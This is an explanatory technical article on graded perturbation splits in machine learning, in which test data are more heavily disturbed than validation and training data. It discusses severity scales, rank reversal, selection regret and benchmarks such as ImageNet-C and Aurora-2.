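# Graded perturbation of training, validation and test data

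## What a graded split is and what it measures

A graded split divides the data in a machine-learning project into training, validation and test sets, with conditions getting harder from one set to the next. A model learns from clean or lightly disturbed examples. Its developers use moderately disturbed examples to choose among versions of it, then test the chosen version on heavily disturbed ones. This design measures how much of the model's performance remains when conditions differ from those in training. It also shows whether the version chosen under moderate disturbance is still the right choice under severe disturbance. Ordinary practice in machine learning is instead to make all three sets as alike as possible.

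### Training, validation and test partitions

Suppose developers want a program to read handwritten digits. They have a large set of small greyscale images, each labelled with the correct digit, and they divide the set into three partitions. The learning algorithm uses the training partition to fit the model's parameters, which are the numbers the model uses to turn an image into an answer.

Developers rarely fit just one model. They try different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training begins, such as the size of the network or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Each setting yields a different model. Developers may also save copies of one network, called checkpoints, at successive points in its training. All of these are candidate models, and model selection means picking one by its score on the validation partition. For example, developers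 who try three learning rates keep the model that misclassifies the fewest validation images. Early stopping applies the same idea to checkpoints. Past a certain point, further training improves the fit to the training images but worsens the results on all others, so developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation error.

The test partition is used to estimate how well the chosen model will do on images that played no part in building or choosing it. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, warns against choosing a model on the test partition, because repeated use of it makes the final estimate too optimistic. The candidate that scores highest on a particular set of images owes part of its score to luck with those images, an advantage it doesn't have on a partition that wasn't used to choose it.

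Developers usually shuffle the images and split them at random into training, validation and test sets. All three sets are then samples from one distribution, meaning one set of probabilities for which images and labels occur. The test score indicates how the model will do on more data of the same kind. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) observe in *Shifts* that this assumption of a single distribution is made throughout machine learning but seldom holds once a model is in use.

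A random split can hide how poorly a model performs on new devices and users. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise a position in a mine from the magnetic field recorded by a smartphone. They ran 112 matched hyperparameter settings under three splits. The median precision, averaged over locations, was 0.992 under a random split. It fell to 0.797 when the validation recordings came from a phone absent from the training data, and to 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. Part of the gap arises because the networks read overlapping stretches of each recording, so a random split puts near-copies of many validation stretches into the training data and inflates the score.

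### Shift, perturbation and severity

The new phone in the mine is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A perturbation is narrower. It is a deliberate change to an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Adding grey speckle to a picture of a 7 is a perturbation if the correct answer is still 7. Perturbing every image in a partition creates a distribution shift, but most shifts in practice happen without deliberate perturbation.

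Severity, written s, is the position of a perturbation or shift on an ordered scale, with s = 0 for clean data. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, require only that the numbers keep the levels in order, so s = 4 need not be twice as bad as s = 2. Their noisy-digit experiment, covered in a later section, uses eleven versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Level 0 is clean, and each further level has stronger Gaussian noise, which randomly brightens or darkens every pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise's standard deviation grows by 0.08 per level. The noise is a faint grain at s = 1. Its standard deviation is 0.32 at s = 4 and 0.8 at s = 10, which is most of the distance from black to white.

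In a graded split on this scale, developers might train models on digits at s = 0 and s = 1, choose among them at s = 4 and test the chosen model at s = 10. They should divide the clean images first and add the noise afterwards. Otherwise the same handwritten 7 could appear in the training set with faint noise and in the test set with strong noise, and a model might classify it correctly by having memorized the image.

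Comparing models across levels calls for a little notation. Let h be a model, x an image and y its correct label. Then R_h(s) is the error of h at severity s, the probability of a wrong answer:

R_h(s) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) from the data at severity s.

This is the textbook definition of prediction error that Raschka gives, with the severity made explicit. If a model misreads 3 in 100 clean digits and 40 in 100 digits at s = 4, its R_h(0) is about 0.03 and its R_h(4) is about 0.40. These values are approximate because developers can only measure the share of errors in a finite partition, which is an estimate of R_h(s). When the model predicts a quantity such as a temperature, R_h(s) is the average size of the error instead of the probability of an error.

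### How far performance falls

Plotting R_h(s) against s gives the model's degradation curve. The weather data of Malinin and colleagues give three points on such a curve for a natural shift. Their models learned to predict air temperature from measurements in tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted validation data came from snowy climates, and the shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates at a time of year further from that of the training data. A single model from 2021 had a root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives large misses extra weight) of 1.59 degrees on validation data that matched the training data, 2.30 on the shifted validation data and 2.60 on the shifted test data.

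Li and colleagues point out that one score on clean data and one on shifted data are consistent with quite different patterns, such as a steady decline or a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Adding a score at an intermediate severity rules out some of these patterns, but three points still don't determine the shape of the curve.

A curve can also rise for two reasons at once: the test data differ from the training data, and they are harder for any model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and any model would do worse there, even one trained on those fields. Similarly, noise at s = 10 may blot out strokes beyond recovery, so some of R_h(10) would remain even if the training partition had contained noise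 of that strength. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues, where possible, train a second model on a mixture that includes data from the test distribution and compare both models on the same test examples.

### Whether the choice holds

The graded split also tests model selection. In an invented example, model A misreads 10 per cent of the digits at s = 4 and model B misreads 14 per cent, so the developers choose A. At s = 10, A misreads 60 per cent and B misreads 45 per cent. This change in which model is better is called a rank reversal. The selection regret is the chosen model's error on the test partition minus the lowest error of any candidate there, here 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. If B had misread 65 per cent at s = 10, both models would have failed badly, but A would still have been the correct choice and the regret would have been zero.

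Selection can therefore still work after a large loss of accuracy. Raschka gives the example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75, 70 and 65 per cent, whose order stays the same if each estimate falls by ten points. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) states that, under shift, choosing the candidate with the lowest validation loss stays useful only if validation ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as their loss in use. More validation data cannot correct the choice if the shift itself changes which model is best.

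Their experiments showed both outcomes. For each task they trained 48 candidates and compared their ranking on validation data with their ranking on deployment data, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On tasks about the properties of molecules, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the deployment molecules differed in structure from the training molecules. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10. In one of these, every protein variant in the deployment data was fitter than the fittest variant in training. The candidate that did best on that deployment data had layers four times as wide as the candidate chosen on validation data, and about twice its learning rate. In both protein tasks the validation data came from the same range as the training data, so the results are evidence against choosing under training conditions, but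 they don't show how well choosing on moderately shifted data would have worked.

Rank reversals can be common even when the regret is small, so a count of reversals is a poor measure of harm without the regret. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), a comparison of models that outline structures in medical images, reports six searches for the best hyperparameter setting. In five of them, the setting that won on unshifted validation data was not the best on at least one shifted test set. But two of the differences were only 0.005 and 0.009 on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1, and in one search the validation winner was also the best of four settings when scores were averaged over three shifted test sets.

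### Four arrangements compared

Severity can differ between partitions in several ways, and each arrangement suits a different question. The table uses the noisy digits as its example.

| Arrangement | Training | Validation | Test | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All partitions clean | s = 0 | s = 0 | s = 0 | How will the chosen model do on more data of the same kind? |
| Clean training and validation, perturbed test | s = 0 | s = 0 | s = 10 | How much does a model chosen on clean data lose under heavy noise? |
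| Graded split | s = 0 and 1 | s = 4 | s = 10 | Does a choice made under moderate noise hold under heavy noise, and how much performance is left? |
| Validation on the test distribution | s = 0 and 1 | s = 10 | s = 10 | How well can selection do when heavily perturbed data are at hand? |

Much work on robustness uses clean training and validation data with a perturbed test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich set a pattern for this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied corruptions such as noise, each at five severities, to a well-known set of photographs and asked that nobody train on the corrupted images. A scale of severities in the test data does not by itself make a graded split. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tests models under progressively larger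 shifts but tunes every method on unshifted data, on the ground that a practitioner has nothing else before deployment. This is clean validation, because the tuning data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Selection on data from the test distribution is called oracle selection because it uses knowledge that developers seldom have. It shows how much a better choice could have improved results. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) describes a similar range of validation sets for models that must combine familiar parts in new ways: one from the training distribution, a second made of the harder examples in the first, and a third that overlaps the test distribution. The set of harder examples most resembles a graded split.

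Validation data can also differ from the training data without being milder than the test data. The validation sets in *WILDS* show a shift "similar to, but distinct from, the test set", and the two shifts often can't be ranked by severity. The satellite images in *WILDS*, used to classify land use, do form a graded split if distance in time stands for severity. Models train on images from before 2013, are validated on images from 2013 to 2015, and are tested on images from 2016 onwards.

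### Why not validate on the hardest data?

Matching the validation data to the hardest conditions would be more direct, but the usual objection is that such data are scarce. Li and colleagues note that strongly shifted data are usually very rare, while developers can often get a reasonable amount of mildly shifted data. Sometimes the hard data do not exist yet, as when a developer choosing a land-use model in 2015 needed images from 2016. Platte and colleagues returned to the mine 34 months after the training recordings with a phone that was not yet on sale when those recordings were made. Even then, developers can collect data from a second phone or a later year, or add noise to the data they have.

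The mine recordings provide some evidence that this helps. The ranking of the 112 settings under the random split had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their ranking on a new phone or a new person, and even this correlation vanished when the researchers excluded a deliberately uninformative type of input. The rankings on the new phone and the new person had a correlation of 0.89, or 0.82 without that input. A choice made on the new phone would therefore have carried over to the new person far better than one made under the random split. However, the recordings of the new person also came from a phone that was new to the model, which favours agreement between the two rankings.

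Anyone can generate noisy digits at s = 10, so developers who only wanted the best classifier for such images would validate on them, and probably train on them too. Holding these images back simulates conditions that nobody can sample in advance. The developers can still score every candidate on them after making their final choice and calculate the regret, which they cannot do for satellite pictures of the next decade.

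## Building a scale of perturbation

For the noisy digits, the standard deviation of the noise is an obvious measure of severity. Other perturbations need their own scale. If the levels of a graded split are in the wrong order, or the heaviest level makes the task impossible, the test results provide little information about the models.

### Four ways to grade

The simplest scale increases the strength of one perturbation. Let x be a digit image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and let e be an array of the same size, filled with random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image at severity s is

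x' = clip(x + 0.08·s·e),

where clip turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. At s = 0 the formula returns the original image. *DISTRACT* (2026), a study of how models follow an object through degraded video, keeps the same array e for a given frame at every severity. Any difference between two levels then comes from the strength of the noise and not from a luckier draw.

In a second scale, severity is the number of perturbations applied. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ each have a fixed strength, then x' = T₁(x) at severity 1, T₂(T₁(x)) at severity 2 and T₃(T₂(T₁(x))) at severity 3. The order has to stay fixed, because blurring an image smooths away much of any noise added earlier, whereas noise added after the blur remains. Li and colleagues instead increase two perturbations together, darkening small photographs and adding grain, since real photographs taken in poor light are dark and grainy.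 This is more realistic than noise alone, but a failure could come from either the darkness or the grain.

The third scale uses a measured variable v, such as a patient's age or an engine's temperature. Developers choose two cut-offs, a and b, and put records with v up to a in the training partition, those between a and b in validation, and those above b in the test partition. This leaves the inputs unaltered, but other variables may change along with v. For example, older patients may also take more medicines.

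The fourth scale grades a misleading correlation. Suppose developers colour the digits so that, in the training partition, 90 per cent of odd digits are red and 90 per cent of even digits are green. A model can then do well by using colour and ignoring shape. Let ρ be the share of images whose colour follows this rule, and let severity be s = 0.9 − ρ. A validation partition with ρ = 0.5 then has severity 0.4, and a test partition with ρ = 0.1 has severity 0.8. Changing ρ changes the proportion of images that follow the rule but leaves the digits equally legible. Li and colleagues mention two earlier studies with three levels of such a correlation. In one, methods that learn without labels were generally more robust than supervised ones, and their advantage grew with severity.

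### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is a widely used scale of the first kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities, producing 75 altered copies of each photograph. They also made four types for validation, one for each family of corruption.

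| Family | Types in the benchmark | Type set aside for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The parameters behind the five levels rise in unequal steps. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code, in which the Gaussian noise for larger photographs has standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, so each level has about one and a half times the noise of the level below. For images 32 pixels across or smaller, the standard deviations range only from 0.04 to 0.10.

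Images at the same severity also differ from each other, since each photograph gets its own pattern of fog, for instance. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds a slight second corruption to the noisy ones. A given severity is harder for some types of corruption than for others, so they divide a model's errors on each type by those of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging over types.

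### Holding out a strength or a kind

Developers can tune their models on the four extra types. Tuning on the 15 test types would make the models look more robust than they are. This design puts different kinds of perturbation in validation and test, whereas a graded split holds out one strength of a single kind, such as heavy Gaussian noise.

Success on more severe versions of one perturbation doesn't imply success on other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work from 2016 in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to generalize to other types. A model chosen for its performance on moderate motion blur may therefore be the right choice for heavy motion blur but the wrong one for an out-of-focus camera.

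Two kinds of perturbation that look the same to people can affect a network differently. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, asked 7,718 people to sort corrupted photographs into 16 categories. The participants' accuracy declined similarly under four types of noise, including Gaussian noise and uniform noise (in which all values within a range are equally likely), but the networks did better under strong uniform noise than under strong Gaussian noise. A kind of perturbation can also be less new to a model than it seems, since training pictures taken from the web probably include blurred and compressed ones.

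If the test set differs from the validation set in both the strength and the kind of perturbation, either difference could cause a rank reversal. Developers can separate the two effects with two test sets, one that applies the validation perturbation at heavy strength and one that applies a new kind at moderate strength. For the second set, developers must judge what strength of the new kind counts as moderate, because matching the severity numbers isn't enough to determine it.

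### Continuous scales

A scale with five levels can leave large gaps. Shen and colleagues estimated how much of the visual information in each photograph survives corruption, on a range from an untouched image to a destroyed one. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, the benchmark's images covered only 33 to 59 per cent of that range. The Gaussian-noise images almost entirely missed the milder half. As a result, one network beat another on the benchmark's Gaussian noise but did worse when the researchers averaged accuracy over the whole range. They filled the gaps by drawing parameter values at random and then grouping the images by how much information had survived.

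Noise and blur are easy to vary continuously, but snowfall is not. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used a diffusion model, a generator that makes a picture by removing noise from a random starting array in many small steps. For each pairing of a class with a shift, such as "ostrich" with "heavy snow", they trained a small set of additional weights. They then added these to the generator's own weights in an adjustable amount:

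θ* = θ + s·θ_shift.

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ_shift for the additional ones. At s = 0 the generator produces an ordinary ostrich, and as s grows, snow builds up around it. The early steps of generation fix the image's layout, so the additional weights act only during the last three quarters of the steps. The published images cover 100 classes and 14 shifts in weather and artistic style, with s running from 0 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5. The generator also accepts values in between.

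With such a scale, developers can find each image's failure point, the lowest severity at which a model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many of the failures under the cartoon style came at s = 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a "comic book" class that the models began to predict. The ranking of the models also changed with severity for some shifts. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low severity and more at high ones.

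Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, define severity by how far the test data lie outside the training data. Let A be the region of possible images that the training distribution covers and B the region that the shifted distribution covers. The intensity of the shift is

I = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |B|,

the share of B that lies outside A. If a quarter of B falls inside A, the intensity is 0.75. To control this share, they used a generator that turns arrays of random numbers into small photographs. They took the training arrays from one region and the test arrays from another, and varied the overlap in three ways. One method enlarges the region, another moves a region of constant size, and the third spreads the arrays further from the centre.

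The classifiers' accuracy fell steadily as the intensity rose, although people could see little difference between the images, so lost detail can't explain most of the errors, as it could under heavy noise. The fall was roughly linear in the average distance from each shifted image to the nearest training image, which Friedman and Chowers use as a stand-in for I because nobody can calculate I exactly from a finite set of images. Severity on this scale depends on the training partition, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 stays at s = 10 whatever that partition contains. A network trained on images from the generator's full range lost no accuracy on the same shifted test images, because they weren't shifted relative to its training data.

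### Checks on a scale

Every level of perturbation must either preserve the correct answer or change it in a known way, with the label updated to match. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a rotation scale for digits must stop well short of 180 degrees; Li and colleagues stop at 80. For some of its corruptions, *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, transforms the marked head positions to match the image.

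Generated images need closer inspection because the generator may lose the object altogether. Dünkel and colleagues used classifiers and human annotators to check a sample of snow and cartoon pictures. At s = 0.5, 2,955 of 2,966 still showed the intended class, but only 2,110 did at s = 2.5. They built an automatic filter to remove the failures, without using any ImageNet-trained models because they planned to test such models. The filter caught 88 per cent of the failures and wrongly removed 12 per cent of the good images. A simpler filter, based only on how well each picture matched a caption, wrongly removed 36 per cent. Many of these were hard images, so removing them made the classifiers look more robust than they were. In a later check of 300 filtered images, people found three that had lost their class.

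Filtering can also change which scenes appear at each level. If developers drop only the heavy-snow pictures that fail, the heavy level has a different and probably easier set of scenes than the light one. Dünkel and colleagues avoid this by scoring models only on random starts whose pictures pass at every severity.

People should still be able to do the task at the heavy end of the scale. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. Shen and colleagues found that human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then quickly, and that the turning point differed between corruptions. The region around that point is a reasonable place for the heavy end, but it isn't a strict limit. The participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and three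 of the networks were more accurate than they were under the strongest Gaussian noise.

Another reason to keep impossible images out of graded splits is that when no model can do better than guessing, all candidates have about the same error and the selection regret is close to zero. A bad choice at moderate severity would then appear harmless.

Error should rise with severity for most models, though not necessarily for every model or image. In *CrowdCC*, all 23 corruptions raised the average error at each of three levels. If one model improves between two levels, that is an interesting result, but if most models do, the levels are probably in the wrong order. The perturbation itself can also fail to increase. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5, an automatic measure of how strongly the shift showed in the picture went up in only 73 per cent of cases.

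Finally, no source item may appear in two partitions. For the digits, dividing the clean images before adding noise ensures this. ImageNet-C's images are corrupted versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so developers who choose a model on the clean versions and test it on the corrupted ones use the same photographs twice. To avoid this, they would have to divide the photographs first. All the pictures that a generator makes from one random start count as one source item, as do all the frames of one video.

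### A test case

In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) checked whether their severity controls made prediction steadily harder. Their benchmark of 200 data tables imitates studies that recruit whoever is easiest to reach. They distort the training data and use test data that represent the whole population, which reverses the usual arrangement.

One method first fits a linear model to all the training rows, which gives each feature a coefficient that measures how strongly the prediction depends on it. It then selects a subset of rows in which the coefficient of a chosen feature comes out larger, smaller or with the opposite sign. Every row is genuine, but the subset contains a misleading correlation. Starting from a smaller subset, targeting a more informative feature or requiring a larger change in the coefficient makes the perturbation more severe.

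The first two controls worked. When the selection started from a tenth of the rows, R², the share of the variation that a model explains, fell by 0.09 to 0.23 for models that predicted a quantity. The loss shrank steadily for every method as the starting subset grew. Distorting one of the most informative features lowered R² by 0.18 to 0.29, compared with less than 0.07 for one of the least informative. Classification tasks showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

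The size of the change in a coefficient did not reliably determine how much performance fell. When the models predicted quantities, strengthening a coefficient further usually reduced performance more, but weakening it further did not consistently do so. In classification, strengthening showed no consistent trend and weakening was more regular. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues suspect that side effects are the reason, because choosing rows to change one coefficient also changes the others. In classification, the median change in the untargeted coefficients was over 100 per cent. If they are right, a fivefold increase differs from a twofold one in its side effects as well as its size, so the scale mixes several perturbations under one number.

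The comparison used only the 27 datasets that allowed every setting, so the two successful controls may be less regular on other datasets. The finished benchmark also leaves out training sets that lower performance by less than 0.1, and those where a larger coefficient change does not lower it further. This makes the benchmark harder and more orderly than the raw controls, and puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. A new method with different weaknesses could look more robust just because the data were not selected for its failures.

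### Equal steps in a parameter

Equal steps in a parameter may not always change the image by equal amounts. In the noisy digits, for example, noise can only brighten a black pixel, because clip sets negative values to 0. Clip also limits the effect of strong noise by setting values above 1 to 1. The typical (root-mean-square) change to the pixel grows by about 0.057 from s = 0 to s = 1, but by only about 0.025 from s = 9 to s = 10, although the noise's standard deviation rises by 0.08 both times.

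The same parameter can also affect two images in opposite ways. Shen and colleagues note that brightening a dark photograph can make its objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount hides its objects.

Equal changes to the image need not be equally difficult either, and the hardest step can depend on the model. With ordinary training, the small networks that Li and colleagues selected at s = 4 fell from 77.8 per cent accuracy at that level to 47.7 at s = 5 and 26.5 at s = 6. Larger networks, selected in the same way, fell from 97.4 to 84.0 and then 54.8. The small networks lost more accuracy in the first step and the large ones lost more in the second, so no spacing of the levels would be even for both.

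Comparisons between kinds of perturbation are weaker still. *DISTRACT* orders severity levels within each perturbation but does not claim that equal levels of two perturbations look equally bad. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tried to align ten corruptions by measuring how similar the images remained to the originals. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the average squared difference between pixels grows. By this measure, at severity 5, a large patch covering part of a photograph did more damage (11.8 decibels) than Gaussian noise (13.4 decibels). Yet the three models they tested classified 47 to 54 per cent of the patched photographs correctly and only 5 to 9 per cent of the noisy ones. A second measure, which compares local structure, ranked the noise as worse.

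### Placing the three partitions

Since neither parameters nor pixel differences measure difficulty well, developers can use pilot models, which they train only to set the scale. Let R̄(s) be the pilots' average error at severity s and R_guess the error of random guessing. The share of their advantage over guessing that the pilots have lost is

d(s) = (R̄(s) − R̄(0)) / (R_guess − R̄(0)).

The value of d is 0 for clean data and 1 when the pilots do no better than chance. The developers might decide in advance to validate where d is about 0.25 and to test where it is about 0.7. If the pilots misread 2 per cent of clean digits and would get 90 per cent wrong by guessing, these targets correspond to error rates of about 24 and 64 per cent. The developers then measure the pilots' error rates at many closely spaced severities and find the two values of s that match the targets. The exact targets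 are a matter of judgement, but the test level should be clearly harder than the validation level and still leave room for one model to beat another.

The scale can come to favour a particular model. In the earlier example, A was better at s = 4 and B at s = 10, so their curves cross between those levels. Anyone who sees both curves before fixing the test level can choose which model wins. The pilot models should therefore not be candidates, and they should include several architectures, because small and large networks lose accuracy at different points. They also need images that are in neither the validation nor the test partition.

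Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem for their six new corruptions by setting all the levels from image similarity before they evaluated any model. However, their example of the patch and the noise shows that a neutral measure can be an inaccurate guide to difficulty. The two methods can be combined by using image similarity to order the levels and rule out gaps, then using the pilots to choose which levels to use for validation and test.

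Whichever method they use, the developers should fix and publish the levels before training the candidates. They can also leave out each pilot in turn and recalculate the levels. If removing one pilot moves the test level from s = 9 to s = 6, the scale depends too much on that pilot, and a single test level would be hard to defend. Testing at several severities would then show whether the chosen model's advantage depends on which test level the developers chose.

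## The training partition: clean data or light perturbation

Developers of a graded split can train on clean data alone or add a little perturbation. For the noisy digits, this means training at s = 0, or at both s = 0 and s = 1. If a model trained only on clean digits still classifies them correctly at s = 10, its robustness arose without exposure to noise. If it also trained on digits at s = 1, the same test measures how far it generalizes from light noise to heavier noise. A better score after training with light noise is therefore not evidence of a better learning method, because the training data were closer to the test conditions.

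### How training severity shapes what a model learns

Training favours the features that best predict the label in the training data, even if those features fail at higher severities. Suppose, for example, that a program has to tell a 3 (y = −1) from an 8 (y = +1) using two measurements of each image. The fine measurement looks for the thin strokes that close the loops of an 8. The coarse measurement compares the amount of ink in the left and right halves. Each measurement equals y plus a Gaussian error. Pixel noise quickly degrades the fine measurement, whose error variance is 0.1 + 0.1s² at severity s. The coarse measurement averages over many pixels, so noise hardly affects it, but variation in handwriting gives it an error variance of 0.4 at every severity.

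The program adds the two measurements with weights w_f (fine) and w_c (coarse) and answers "8" if the sum is positive. Its error is

R(s) = Φ(−(w_f + w_c) / √(w_f²(0.1 + 0.1s²) + 0.4w_c²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the two errors are independent, R is lowest at the training severity when each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that measurement's variance. On clean data the weights are in the ratio 10 to 2.5, and at s = 1 they are in the ratio 5 to 2.5.

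| Trained at | Share of weight on the fine measurement | Error at s = 0 | Error at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 80% | 0.02% | 35% |
| s = 1 | 67% | 0.04% | 32% |
| s = 4 | 19% | 2.6% | 10% |
| s = 10 | 4% | 5.0% | 5% |

Training with light noise moves the weights only slightly in the right direction, because the fine measurement is still the more reliable one at s = 1. The benefit depends on how much light noise already damages the features that fail under heavier noise. If the noise term in the fine measurement's variance were ten times as large, training at s = 1 instead of s = 0 would cut the error at s = 10 from 45 to 36 per cent.

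Real networks use many overlapping features, and some are easier to learn than others. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on simple pictures of coloured shapes in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021). When the task was to name the colour, every method they tried generalised perfectly to shapes absent from training, but when the task was to name the shape, not all of them generalised to new colours. This would make sense if networks learn colour more easily than shape and rely on it even when it doesn't help.

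### Noisy speech: the Aurora-2 design

Speech researchers were comparing clean and noisy training in 2000 with Aurora-2, a benchmark of spoken digit strings mixed with recorded background noise. Its severity scale is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where lower values mean more severe noise. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

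Both training modes in *Adversarial Multi-Task Deep Learning for Noise-Robust Voice Activity Detection* (2022) use the same 8,440 utterances. One mode leaves them clean, while the other combines four noises (subway, babble, car and exhibition hall) with five levels (clean, 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB), using 422 utterances for each combination. The tests range from clean speech to −5 dB, so their two hardest levels are noisier than anything in training. One test set uses the four training noises, and another uses four new ones, recorded in a restaurant, a street, an airport and a train station.

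Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001), in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, report how much their method improved on the standard recogniser, whose error rates can be calculated from their figures. Its average word error rate over the levels from 20 to 0 dB was about 39.9 per cent after clean training and 13.6 per cent after noisy training. The rates were 38.7 and 12.2 per cent on the four familiar noises, and 44.2 and 13.7 per cent on the four new ones. Noisy training thus removed about two-thirds of the errors, and helped as much with new noises as with familiar ones.

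Training on noise helped much less at noise levels outside the training range. With SPLICE added, the noise-trained recogniser misrecognised 16 per cent of words at 5 dB, the edge of that range, 39 per cent at 0 dB and 75 per cent at −5 dB. SPLICE barely changed this recogniser's overall error, so its performance without SPLICE must have declined in much the same way. Training at −5 dB would not remove all of the decline, because noise that loud masks part of the speech.

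SPLICE learns a separate correction for each noise and level in the training set. It reduced the noise-trained recogniser's error on the four training noises from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent but raised it on new noises from 13.7 to 18.0 per cent. Developers who had validated on the training noises would have adopted SPLICE and got more errors on new noises, such as those in a restaurant.

Aurora-2's noisy training data includes speech at 5 dB, which is not light perturbation by the standards of a graded split. A graded version could train on the clean and 20 dB groups, validate at 10 dB and test at 0 dB. The related Aurora-4 task is closer to this arrangement, although its training and test ranges overlap. *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models* (2021) gives Aurora-4's range as 10 to 20 dB in training and 5 to 15 dB in testing. Aurora-2 dates from the time of statistical recognisers, but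 *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025) used it to test deep networks.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Image networks of the late 2010s transferred much less from one kind of noise to another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, where guessing would give about 6 per cent accuracy. Each network was trained on one type of distortion, at strengths drawn evenly from those used in the tests, so only the type of distortion changed between training and testing.

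Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa. The two look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one of these two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

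In one of their comparisons, adding uniform noise to a network's training seemed to improve its results on several distortions. But the networks trained on two distortions made 200 passes through the data, while those trained on one made 100. Doubling the passes also helped a network trained on uniform noise alone, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. Measuring what light perturbation adds therefore requires giving the clean-trained model the same number of passes and the same amount of tuning.

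It isn't obvious why training on some kinds of noise helped with new kinds in speech but not in photographs. The speech and image recognisers were of different types, and Aurora-2's new noises may also resemble the ones used in training. Restaurant noise, for example, contains a lot of babble, which was one of the training noises. The near-equal error rates on familiar and unfamiliar noises may therefore reflect the choice of noises more than a property of speech recognition.

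More recent work takes networks pretrained on a large general collection of images and fine-tunes them, which means continuing their training on a smaller set for the task at hand. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 240 combinations of network, training objective and fine-tuning procedure on six datasets. Fine-tuning used adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm computes to cause mistakes. They changed no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range, so they were light in size, though not necessarily in effect. The tests also included other adversarial perturbations and 11 common corruptions, such as blur and snow.

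Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled collections often did best. When little computing power was available for fine-tuning, networks whose pretraining had already included adversarial perturbations clearly did best. Robustness to new perturbations therefore depended heavily on pretraining. But every combination included training on perturbed data, so the comparison can't show how much light perturbation improved on clean data.

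### When augmentation breaks the design

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the original examples. Developers who receive digits at s = 0 and s = 1 could easily add noise up to s = 10 themselves. Their training data would then no longer be limited to clean or lightly perturbed digits.

Whether strong augmentation of the training data is allowed depends on the rules and purpose of the benchmark. If the purpose is to learn how far a model can generalize from clean or lightly perturbed images to more severe ones, no training image may reach the validation severity after augmentation. If the purpose is to find the best system for conditions that nobody could sample, strong augmentation is legitimate, and some competition teams have relied on it. The test score then partly reflects how well the developers guessed the test perturbations. Two teams with the same training files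 may get very different scores because they guessed differently, and the difference is little evidence about their learning methods.

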